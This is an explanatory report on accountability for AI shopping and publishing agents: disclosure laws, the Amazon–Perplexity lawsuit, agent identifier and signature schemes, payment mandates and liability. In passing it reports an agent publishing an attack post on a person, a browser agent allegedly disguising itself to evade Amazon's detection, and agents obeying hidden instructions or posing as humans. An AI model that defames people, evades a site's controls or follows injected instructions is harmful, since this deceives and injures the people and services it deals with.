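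Customers see less. Only sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue on the marketplace, which Ada would reach by selling 800 posters, must disclose anything to buyers. They must give a name, an address and a means of contact, but the name may be the one they trade under. A seller who works from home can ask the marketplace to show only a state and country, and the means of contact may be the marketplace's own messaging system. A customer could therefore learn only that the seller is called "Ada" and is in Oregon, and Ada itself could answer the customer's messages. A seller who fails to answer customers within a reasonable time can lose the right to hide the address.

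The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online traders, however few sales they make. Before a trader can sell to EU consumers, the marketplace must obtain their name, address, phone number, email address, payment account details and a copy of an identity document, along with any trade register number and a promise to sell only lawful goods. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check these details, and the trader's name and contact details, including the address, must appear with the product. Small marketplaces and private individuals selling their used belongings are exempt. This rule is more useful to an agent's customers than any AI label because it gives them the name and address they need to make a claim. But it can also force an illustrator who works from home to publish an address they would rather keep private.

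Neither law would have covered Robb's keyboard, and both have gaps. An operator can stay below the American threshold by spreading sales across several marketplaces, and a fraudster can register with stolen documents. A buyer may also be unable to get compensation from a verified seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a woman said that a replacement laptop battery she had bought on Amazon exploded and burned her. The seller, listed as "E-Life", was a Hong Kong company that never appeared in court. A California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be held strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped it. Amazon could be held liable in the same way if an agent's operator could not be found and the goods had gone through its warehouse.

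### What marketplaces allow agents to do

Marketplaces have been fairly relaxed about agents that sell, since a registered seller answers for the account. They are stricter about agents that buy.

| Service | An agent that sells | An agent that buys |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May work in a registered seller's account if it identifies itself and stops when Amazon asks | Must identify itself and stay on public pages |
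| eBay | May help a registered seller, who answers for the listings | Needs eBay's permission to order without human review, since February 2026 |
| Etsy | May help a registered seller; listings must disclose AI-made designs, which have to come from the seller's own prompts | Mainly through partners, such as ChatGPT from September 2025 |
| Shopify | May run much of a shop, but the merchant holds the account | Default notice to bots in July 2025 barred checkout without a final review step; approved channels are open |

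Etsy's rule on designs assumes that the seller is a human with ideas. If the illustrator tells Ada to invent posters and Ada writes the prompts for an image generator, it is unclear whether the prompts count as the seller's own. Shopify differs from the other companies because it supplies software to independent shops that customers find under their own names. The marketplace identity checks generally don't apply there, although payment companies run their own.

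### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that can make purchases. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes this agent, called the Assistant, as an option. A customer can log in to Amazon and tell the Assistant to find and buy something. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that it could not tell the Assistant's activity from a human's.

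Browsers identify themselves with a line of text, called a user-agent string, that they send with each page request. Amazon wanted Perplexity's browser, Comet, to disclose in this string that an agent was active. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon sued in November, comparing Comet to a trespasser who uses code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity had called the earlier legal threat "bullying", as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports.

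The complaint goes back to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. Amazon says it detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released new versions to evade it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the user-agent string to avoid detection.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. She thought Perplexity had probably broken federal and Californian hacking laws, because it had the customers' permission to enter the accounts but not Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold a week later. The court set the order aside on 4 August.

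In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that it was the customer who had accessed Amazon, with help from the Assistant in the Comet browser. Comet runs on the customer's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence so far, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judge also reasoned that the federal statute, which punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, refers to a person, and that the Assistant is a tool.

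Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The statute also creates crimes, so courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of defendants. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. The company warned that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it.

The ruling fits the view in contract law that an agent is its user's instrument, but it is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as having access. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*).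 The latest ruling came on 10 September, when the court left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with its own servers' activity. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

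Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. A popup told customers that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". This wording implies that the customer broke the terms, since the customer is the one who has a contract with Amazon. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and scrapes account data. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. The August ruling may protect Meta less than Perplexity, because Muse runs in Meta's cloud and a Meta computer therefore seems to make the request when Muse opens a page on Amazon.

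### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon has not always met that standard. Its own "Buy for Me" feature buys goods from other companies' websites, and in January 2026 small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon replied that the shops could opt out.

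The objection to identification is that a shop can use it to turn rivals away. Smith observed that the string Amazon wanted would let it block the Assistant. Amazon sells its own agents, and it earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*. Advertising has little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but a rule that only Amazon enforces would also protect its advertising income.

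Identification matters less for accountability here than it did with MJ Rathbun, because the customer has logged in and Amazon already has a name, an address and a payment card. But Amazon can't see whether the customer or the software chose the item, which could matter in a dispute over a mistaken order or a fraudulent payment. It seems fair to require agents to identify themselves at checkout, as long as large marketplaces cannot refuse an agent merely because a competitor made it. Signed requests would be harder to fake than a user-agent string, which any program can set to any text.

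## Identifiers that link an agent to a responsible person

Amazon can find the person behind a shopping agent because the customer has logged in, but someone attacked in an agent's blog post usually has no such record to consult. Companies and researchers are therefore working on agent identifiers, which are checkable records that distinguish one agent from others and can lead to whoever is responsible for it. Official guidance in several countries now treats traceable identity as a basic requirement for agents, meaning that others can establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. No scheme for this is in wide use yet.

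### What an identifier attaches to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier similar to an aircraft's tail number, which links an individual aircraft to its maintenance and incident records. The identifier would refer to an "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with its user and history. In the simplest version, the identifier has one part that all instances of a system share and another that is unique to the instance. The unique part matters because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

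A long-running agent like Ada fits this scheme less neatly because the illustrator can switch it to another model and it can edit its own character file. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often confuse: the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority that a person has delegated. Thousands of other customers use the same model, the configuration can change overnight, and the process ends whenever the server restarts. Only the delegated authority links Ada to the illustrator. For accountability, the identifier should be attached to the delegation, with the model, configuration and process treated as details that may change.

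Many companies don't give each agent its own identity, even internally. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys, making it hard to tell afterwards which agent acted.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID should initially include or link to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. They leave out the user's name because they think including it may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. An investigator would normally use the ID to identify the company running the agent, then ask that company for the customer's details.

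The paper illustrates this with a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. After complaints, the police follow the links back to the original agent and, with a warrant if necessary, to the user. The paper concedes that the police could also trace the internet addresses, so the IDs might only save them time.

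A counterparty could use the ID sooner. If Ada flooded forums with spam, each forum could block its account, but that would not warn the next one. With a shared ID, the forums could report the same agent to the company running it, which could shut it down. But Ada runs on a server the illustrator rents, so no such company exists. Chan and colleagues leave agents that users run themselves to future work, although the owners of such agents are often the hardest to find.

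### Building the link step by step

Most designs rely on digital signatures. A program generates two matching keys and signs a message with the private one. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature came from its partner and that nobody has altered the message since. The signature does not show who holds the private key, so somebody has to connect the key to a person. For Ada, the process could go like this:

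1. The illustrator proves their identity to an issuer, such as a bank or a registry, by showing a passport.
2. The issuer gives the illustrator a credential, which is a signed file confirming that it has checked the holder of a particular public key.
3. The illustrator creates a separate pair of keys for Ada and signs a delegation, which might let Ada publish posts and sell posters for up to $100 each until the end of the month.
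4. Ada signs an offer to a customer and presents the delegation and the credential with it.
5. The customer's software checks that Ada's key signed the offer, that the delegation covers it and has not expired, and that the credential comes from an issuer the customer trusts. It also sends a random number for Ada to sign, so that nobody can reuse a recording of an earlier exchange.
6. If Ada's key leaks, or the illustrator retires Ada, the illustrator cancels the delegation and later checks fail.

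If Ada passes work to another agent, Ada signs a further delegation, which should never give the new agent powers that Ada lacks. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, handles a single delegation well but cannot handle a chain of them.

Cancelling a credential is probably the least reliable step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that without a central provider there is no dependable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems use credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. Cancelling a credential also doesn't switch the agent off. Ada would keep posting, and only readers whose software checks signatures would notice.

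A stolen key is more dangerous than an expired one, because the thief's posts would be traced to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. They also worry that verified users will lend their IDs, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Lending seems less of a problem for accountability than theft, since the ID still identifies a person who chose to lend it and can say who borrowed it.

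Even when nobody has stolen or lent anything, a valid signature shows only that somebody used Ada's key within the limits the illustrator set. The owner could have typed the post instead of the agent, as on Moltbook.

### Hiding the name until a court asks for it

The illustrator may not want every customer to know their legal name. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an alternative that participants designed at an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and standards bodies. The owner registers with an independent registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier for the agent. As with a car's license plate, most people can't identify the owner from it, but the registry can connect it to a person or company.

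The registry also holds a profile of the agent that lists the models it uses, what it is allowed to do and who gave it that authority. Counterparties decide how much to check. A customer buying a $25 poster might check only that the identifier exists, whereas a bank might ask for proof of authority before a large transfer. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only if the agent caused harm, and only through due process of law.

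If Ada accused a rival shop of selling stolen designs, the rival would save the signed post and ask a court to order the registry to name the illustrator who owns Ada. The illustrator's name could stay private until the court agreed. The rival would then have someone to sue. But the registry accepts any legal person, so an agent's owner could be a shell company with no money. A registry would help victims more if it also recorded who controls each company.

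The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing login standards means that each counterparty sees a different one. This stops two shops from linking their records of the same customer, but also stops two victims from discovering that the same agent attacked them both, unless the registry tells them. The registry would therefore need a procedure for handling complaints without naming the owner.

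Hadfield and colleagues say little about which courts could order disclosure. If the registry were in one country and the victim in another, the victim might need help from courts in both. That would be a slow and expensive way to pursue a libel claim over a blog post.

### Who issues the identifier

The main designs differ mostly in whom they trust to issue an identifier and in what they check before issuing it.

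The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties agents to internet domains. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, was running the service months before it became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that 11 organisations support it. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which a registration authority confirms that the applicant controls a domain and then issues two certificates. The authority uses the same automated check that websites already use to get encryption certificates. The news site It's FOSS explains that the agent's name contains a version number and that a public log records every registration, renewal and revocation. Nobody can change an old entry unnoticed, and a separate tool can check the records without contacting the registry.

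ANS suits a company with a well-known domain. If Luna had a name under Andon Labs' domain, its suppliers could be fairly sure which company it worked for. The link is weaker for an individual. Public domain directories usually hide an individual owner's details, and the company that sold the domain may know only the owner's email address and payment card. ANS is also unfinished. The April protocol is an independent submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, on the project's own site, describes the ANS specifications as drafts.

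Another IETF draft, *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), proposes a registry specifically for agents, structured like the domain name system, with a governing body, registry operators and competing registrars. It is one person's proposal, not a standard, and its May version expired on 24 November. Its main idea is to tie each identity to a hardware chip or security key whose private key nobody can copy off the device. Each device supports one identity, so an owner with 88 agents, the Moltbook average, would need 88 devices, which would cost about $4,400 using $50 security keys.

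That cost matters only if services require a hardware key, since the lowest of Drake's five levels of trust accepts an ordinary software key. The draft acknowledges that a hardware key also doesn't help if malicious software on the owner's computer uses the chip to sign something. Nor would it help if an agent followed a stranger's hidden instructions, since the agent would sign with its genuine key. Drake's company has tested the system with just over 20 identities, and it owns the email and chat services that accept them.

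The more serious weakness is that the scheme does not require a human operator. The registrar may hold an operator's email address, but the scheme mainly lets services recognise a returning agent. The agent's identity is permanent, even if its owner loses or replaces the device, so other services can build up a record of its behaviour. A victim still needs someone who can pay compensation.

Decentralised identifiers do not need a central registrar. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) that central issuance is a poor fit for software that people can copy or retire within seconds on platforms that don't trust one another. An owner can instead create an identifier from a public key, and others can look it up in a shared register, typically a blockchain (a ledger that no single party controls). Ramil and colleagues add a time-limited delegation that ties the agent's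 acts to a human.

Anyone can create such an identifier, so it proves nothing about its owner until a trusted issuer vouches for the owner. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. The argument about speed also applies less to people than to agents. An issuer could check the illustrator's passport once, and the illustrator's software could then sign a new delegation for each copy of Ada without contacting the issuer again.

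### Proving what ran as well as who owns it

A key can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier framework that includes ANS because it records the model only as a label that outside issuers certify. An owner could build a good reputation and then substitute a malicious model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with the behaviour its owner registered. This could catch a substitution, but a strict check would probably raise many false alarms. MJ Rathbun's operator switched models routinely, and many honest owners do so to save money.

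In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also try to prove which code ran. The owner passes an identity check, and a blockchain records the result without the owner's name. The agent's identifier combines the owner's pseudonym with digital fingerprints of the program and its security configuration. Before sensitive actions, the software compares the face in front of the camera with a stored template of the owner's face. After each turn, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that the registered program handled the turn correctly without seeing its contents. Each proof also covers the previous one, so nobody can replace or reorder earlier turns.

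Lin and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on an ordinary Apple M1 computer. Producing the proofs took 15 seconds for the face check, 31 seconds for the configuration and about 40 seconds for each of three turns. Checking a proof took between 14 and 93 milliseconds. The delay from producing proofs would be tolerable for an agent that sells posters but not for one that trades on a fast market.

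The proofs also grow by about 250 kilobytes per turn. If that continued, an agent that took a turn every half hour for 59 hours, the length of MJ Rathbun's recorded run, would end with a proof of about 30 megabytes. A practical system would have to start a new chain from time to time.

Registering the owner used 390,325 units of gas, the Ethereum blockchain's measure of computing work, and registering the agent used 507,763. The price of gas varies. At ten billionths of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, the two registrations would cost about $27, and each later change to the agent's record would cost about $4. If the record covered Ada's character file, the illustrator would have to approve and pay for every edit. That would be a nuisance, but it would produce the dated history of changes that was missing in the MJ Rathbun case.

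The face check is a poor fit for this kind of agent. Ada is useful because it works while the illustrator is asleep, but if publishing counts as a sensitive action, someone has to be at the camera when Ada posts. If publishing doesn't count, the check does nothing to supervise Ada's posts. The proofs show only that the registered program processed a post, not that the post is true or harmless.

| Design | Who issues the identifier | Who can find the owner | What hinders copying | State of development |
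|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop proposal (Hadfield and colleagues) | An independent registry | The registry, or an escrow holder after a legal order | Not specified | Proposal |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority, after a domain check | The domain seller; anyone, if the domain is a known company's | Secrecy of the private key | In operation; specifications still drafts |
| Drake's registry | Competing registrars | The registrar, if it has an operator's email address | A chip or security key, except at the lowest level | Individual draft; just over 20 test identities |
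| Decentralised identifiers | The owner, with credentials from an outside issuer | The outside issuer, if there is one | Secrecy of the private key; code and behaviour checks in Ramil and colleagues' version | Mature standards, but no widely trusted issuer for agents |
| Binding Agent ID | The owner, through a blockchain, after an identity check | Presumably whoever checked the owner's identity | Face check and proofs of the running code | Research prototype |

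### Copies and mergers

If somebody copies Ada's server along with its software key, the original and the copy can both sign as Ada. A hardware key prevents this, but the illustrator can still run ten copies that all use the same chip. This hardly affects liability, because all ten act under the illustrator's authority. It matters more for evidence, because a court may need to know which copy made a promise and what instructions it had.

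Chan and colleagues propose giving each branch of a conversation its own ID with a link to its ancestor. They admit a user can break the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that can track an agent's family tree, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Merging agents can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose the illustrator and a print shop combine their agents into one that designs and ships posters. Chan and colleagues would give the new agent an ID that links to both of the originals. An investigator could then trace it to both owners, but would not know which of them should pay for a poster that never arrived. The owners could settle this beforehand by both signing the new agent's delegation and stating what each is responsible for.

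### Who would enrol?

All the designs share the problem that operators with something to hide will not register. Hadfield and colleagues say that their scheme could begin without new legislation, but it is easy to avoid because counterparties may ignore identity altogether. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could slow down agents without IDs, though for now they recommend only limited experiments in which those agents keep their access.

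Honest operators may also have nowhere to get an identifier. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but people who run agents themselves have no comparable issuer. Like Chan and colleagues, they point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that helped make encryption almost universal on the web by automating website certificates. The comparison is only partly apt, because a program can check who controls a domain for almost nothing, while checking passports costs money and the issuer may be held responsible for its mistakes.

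Even a compulsory scheme would depend on services recognising agents. An agent can sign up as a human, and some of the University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit stayed active for months. A service could prevent this by making every user prove they are either a registered agent or a person, but this would burden humans too. Researchers are developing "proof of personhood", which confirms that an account belongs to a unique human without revealing who it is. If it works well, it would be a better basis for agent IDs than trying to detect agents by their behaviour.

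Drake thinks agents should be identifiable because the reasons for letting people use pseudonyms, such as dignity and free political speech, do not apply to machines. This overlooks the agent's owner, who may be a dissident speaking through it. In the United States, the legal protection of anonymous leaflets would give such an owner a good argument against a general registration law for agents.

Disclosure by court order is safe only if the courts are trustworthy. An authoritarian government could find its critics through the same procedure that lets Ada's rival find the illustrator. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could force companies to reveal users, that attackers could steal the records, and that businesses could track an ID across sites as they now track people with cookies. Pairwise identifiers would make this tracking harder, but they wouldn't protect users from a government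 that controls the registry.

These risks are a good reason to make registration compulsory only where an agent can do the most damage to strangers. Chan and colleagues single out large financial transactions and services for contacting people. Selling to the public should also require registration, since many places already require sellers to identify themselves. An agent that only publishes could remain unregistered.

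### What the designs would have revealed about MJ Rathbun

MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even when apologising, so this person probably would not have registered voluntarily. Suppose instead that GitHub had required an identifier for every agent account and the operator had complied.

Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, each model company would have issued IDs for the sessions it ran. Shambaugh could have learned which companies to ask, and they might have known who was paying. But the operator kept switching models, so each company would have held only part of the record. Somebody would also have had to adapt OpenClaw to attach the IDs to what the agent published.

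ANS would have required a domain that the operator controlled, but the agent's website was on GitHub. The public would have seen the domain name, and the company that sold it might have had payment details. The agent would probably have qualified only for one of the lower levels in Drake's registry, because it ran in a virtual machine. The registrar might have had an email address, which GitHub already had.

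Shambaugh would have learned little more from a decentralised identifier without a credential than from the key he asked people to post, since both show control of the agent but not the name of the person who controls it.

The workshop's registry would have held the operator's name, but Shambaugh would have needed a court order to get it. His defamation claim was arguable but not strong, so a judge might have refused to order the disclosure.

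Binding Agent ID would have done the most to establish who caused the attack. Its proofs cover the operator's messages, the model's replies and each tool's results, without revealing them. If the operator had later handed over the transcripts, voluntarily or under a court order, anyone could have checked them against the proofs. The check would have shown whether the operator sent an order in the eighth hour and, if the registered configuration had included SOUL.md, whether the published file was the one in use. If the operator had typed the article by hand, the record would have contained no matching turn.

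## Signed web requests and proof of authority to pay

An identifier can link an agent to its owner, but most disputes are about a single act, such as an order or a post. Tying that act to somebody requires a record that only the agent could have produced. Engineers have made the most progress with signed web requests, where the signature shows which service sent the request, and with signed mandates, which show what a customer allowed an agent to buy.

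### Web Bot Auth

When an agent opens a page or submits a form, its software sends the website a request. Web Bot Auth is a method of signing these requests so that the site can check where they come from. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version for an IETF working group. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

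The company that runs the agent generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed place on its own domain. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and adds three lines to the request. The first holds the signature. The second lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The third gives the address of the directory. The site receiving the request fetches the directory, finds the key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.

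Such a signature is hard to fake, unlike the user-agent string at issue between Amazon and Perplexity. It is also more informative than an internet address, which may lead only to the cloud company if the agent runs on a rented server.

At a minimum, the signature covers the name of the site and the address of the directory. It doesn't have to cover the page, the type of request or anything the agent wrote. Suppose a customer's agent looks at Ada's posters and somebody who handles the traffic copies the signature. Until the signature expires, that person could attach it to a different request to the same site, even an order, and the check would succeed. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and an agent can choose to sign more of the request. Covering the text is optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a signature that doesn't cover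 the text is poor evidence that an agent posted a particular accusation.

A valid signature proves that someone with the service's key signed the covered parts of a request. Meunier and Major write that this "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Everyone who uses the same hosted agent may send requests under the same company's signature. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to one identifiable person, because sites could use them to track that person. A site with a complaint would therefore have to ask the company which customer gave the instruction, and the company could answer only if it had kept a record.

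Ada's illustrator could publish a key on their own domain, then drop that domain and start again with another. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and it does not try to prevent this. The signature goes to the site with the request, so readers of a post never see it. If MJ Rathbun had signed its requests, Shambaugh would still have needed GitHub's logs to learn anything from the signatures.

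Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The working group's first draft dates from September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. Some services already use the method, and the draft lets sites accept an older format that deployed agents still send.

### Tying a card to an agent

Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, on the same kind of signature. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how the shop reassembles the signed parts of the request and tests them with the agent's public key. The shop checks the result against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Ada's shop therefore learns that Visa has approved the agent, which it could not learn from Web Bot Auth alone. Further signed fields can help the shop recognise the customer and take payment.

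Anyone who obtains an ordinary card number can try to use it, so Visa replaces the number with a token specific to the agent. In the system Visa documents for developers, the customer registers a card, sets up a passkey (a login key that stays on her device), and uses the passkey to approve an instruction. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes for no more than $100, and states that the network checks each purchase against such limits in real time. The agent can type its token into a shop's normal guest checkout, so the shop may not need new software.

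Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives agents their own tokens. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from an AI company, counts more than 30 card issuers but only four merchants. Agents already shop on a far larger scale outside these schemes. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged more than $200. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, so an agent's purchase probably looks like any other card payment to many shops. EMVCo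 (2026), the card industry's technical body, says only that it may consider a common marker for agent transactions.

### Mandates

A token shows which agent paid but not exactly what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this in mandates, which are signed files stating what an agent may do. It uses a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money.

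The customer can approve a finished order, or she can sign "open" mandates that set her conditions and let the agent shop while she is away. In the second case, the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the screen on which the customer approves a mandate must not depend on a language model, and ordinary code must do all the checking.

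Mastercard developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for secure logins, explains that AP2 defines how the parties exchange permission, and Verifiable Intent turns the permission into evidence that a bank or shop can check for itself. Verifiable Intent also works without AP2.

Google and Mastercard have handed both systems to the FIDO Alliance for standardisation. AP2 is at version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the customer is away. In July 2026 Lumar's *AP2*, a guide for website owners, described adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat. An agent can use mandates only at shops that support them. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so shops may have to support several.

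### One poster, bought by an agent

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy an A2 fox poster from Ada's shop by Friday, for no more than $30. The shop and the agent both support AP2. Ada can handle the conversation, but the shop's checkout software has to verify the mandates. The credential provider in the table is the company that releases the card details, such as a wallet app or the customer's bank.

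| Message | Signed by | Who may have it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates with the customer's conditions and the agent's public key | The customer, or possibly her agent's provider | The agent; the shop and the credential provider get the parts they need |
| Request for the poster | The agent's provider, if it uses Web Bot Auth | The shop, in its server log |
| Checkout: one A2 fox poster, $25 | The shop | The agent and the shop |
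| Closed payment mandate | The agent | The agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor |
| Card credential limited to this checkout | Depends on the payment method | The shop and the payment processor |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | The agent and the shop |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | The agent, the credential provider, the processor and possibly the network |
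| Checkout receipt | The shop | The agent and the shop |

Both closed mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the shop's signed checkout. If anyone changes the size or the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and confirms that each receipt belongs to its mandate. The credential provider checks the spending limit and the shop checks the conditions on the goods, so Ada need not learn that the customer would have paid $30.

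These records would settle many disputes about what the shop offered and what the customer approved. They don't include the customer's conversation with the agent or the agent's reasons for choosing one poster over another. If Ada promised free returns in a chat but the promise was not in the checkout, no mandate would record it. The messages also don't prove what was in the parcel, and AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records.

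AP2 accepts approval from an agent provider on a trusted list in place of the customer's own signature. If the customer later says she never approved the order, the main evidence against her may come from the company whose software she blames.

### Who bears the loss

If the checkout said A2 and the shop sends an A3 print, the illustrator bears the loss. Card networks let the customer's bank reverse a payment for goods that do not match their description. Under US Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, goods not delivered as agreed count as a billing error if the customer complains in writing within 60 days of the statement. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no such rule. EU payment law does not help either, because she authorised the payment, but EU consumer law lets her demand the right size.

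The agent might instead have ordered A3 by mistake. If the open mandate specified A2, the shop should have rejected the order. If it specified only "fox poster", every check would pass and the customer would probably have to pay. TinyFish quotes Visa's rules as making cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". US protection against unauthorised payments would not normally apply, because the customer had allowed the agent to buy. An EU customer could still cancel within 14 days, but would usually have to pay the return postage.

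She might also have a claim against the agent's provider. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud. TinyFish found no public dispute code for agent mistakes at Visa or Mastercard, and no field for a mandate in their dispute files, so there may be nowhere to submit the best evidence even if it exists.

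A price of $45 should cause no loss, because the credential provider should refuse to release the card. But suppose faulty software lets the payment through. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a consumer who lends someone her card is liable even if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting the transfers. That rule is meant for a relative or colleague whose private limit the bank cannot see. Applying it to a limit in the payment system's own records would be harsh, and a court could well find that the agent had no authority above $30. A similar argument applies under Regulation Z, because liability under it depends on whether the person who used the credit card had actual, implied or apparent authority.

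EU law protects her better. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank has to prove that she did. Even if she authorised a card payment, she can ask for her money back within eight weeks if she had not approved the exact amount and it was more than she could reasonably have expected. A signed limit of $30 is good evidence of what she expected.

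Limits that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look fine to the shop that receives it, even if the fourth takes the total over the limit. AP2 forbids an agent to move on to another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, but this relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. EMVCo's draft of 1 September 2026 proposes shared "Intent Services" where the companies handling a payment could look up the customer's instructions and their current state.

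The law is clearest when a thief has stolen the credential. A thief who copies only the token should gain little, since it works only for the authorised agent. If the thief also has the agent's key, the payment is unauthorised. A US credit card customer owes at most $50, and generally nothing if the thief used only the card details online. A US debit card customer can lose up to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of finding out, up to $500 if she reports it later, and more if she ignores a statement for over 60 days. An EU bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. She can owe up to €50, or nothing if she could not have noticed the theft, but these limits don't apply if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

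The bank may then pass the loss on to the shop. Under the card networks' usual rules for online fraud, the merchant pays unless the cardholder's bank authenticated the purchase. The illustrator could lose both the poster and the $25, although Ada did nothing wrong.

EU authentication rules are awkward for agents that shop alone. For online payments, the customer's authentication normally has to be linked to a specific amount and seller, and she may not know either when she sets her conditions. Banks can exempt payments of up to €30 within certain limits, and this exemption might cover one of Ada's posters but not Muse's average purchase. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer owes nothing for fraud she took no part in.

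### Attacks that leave the signatures intact

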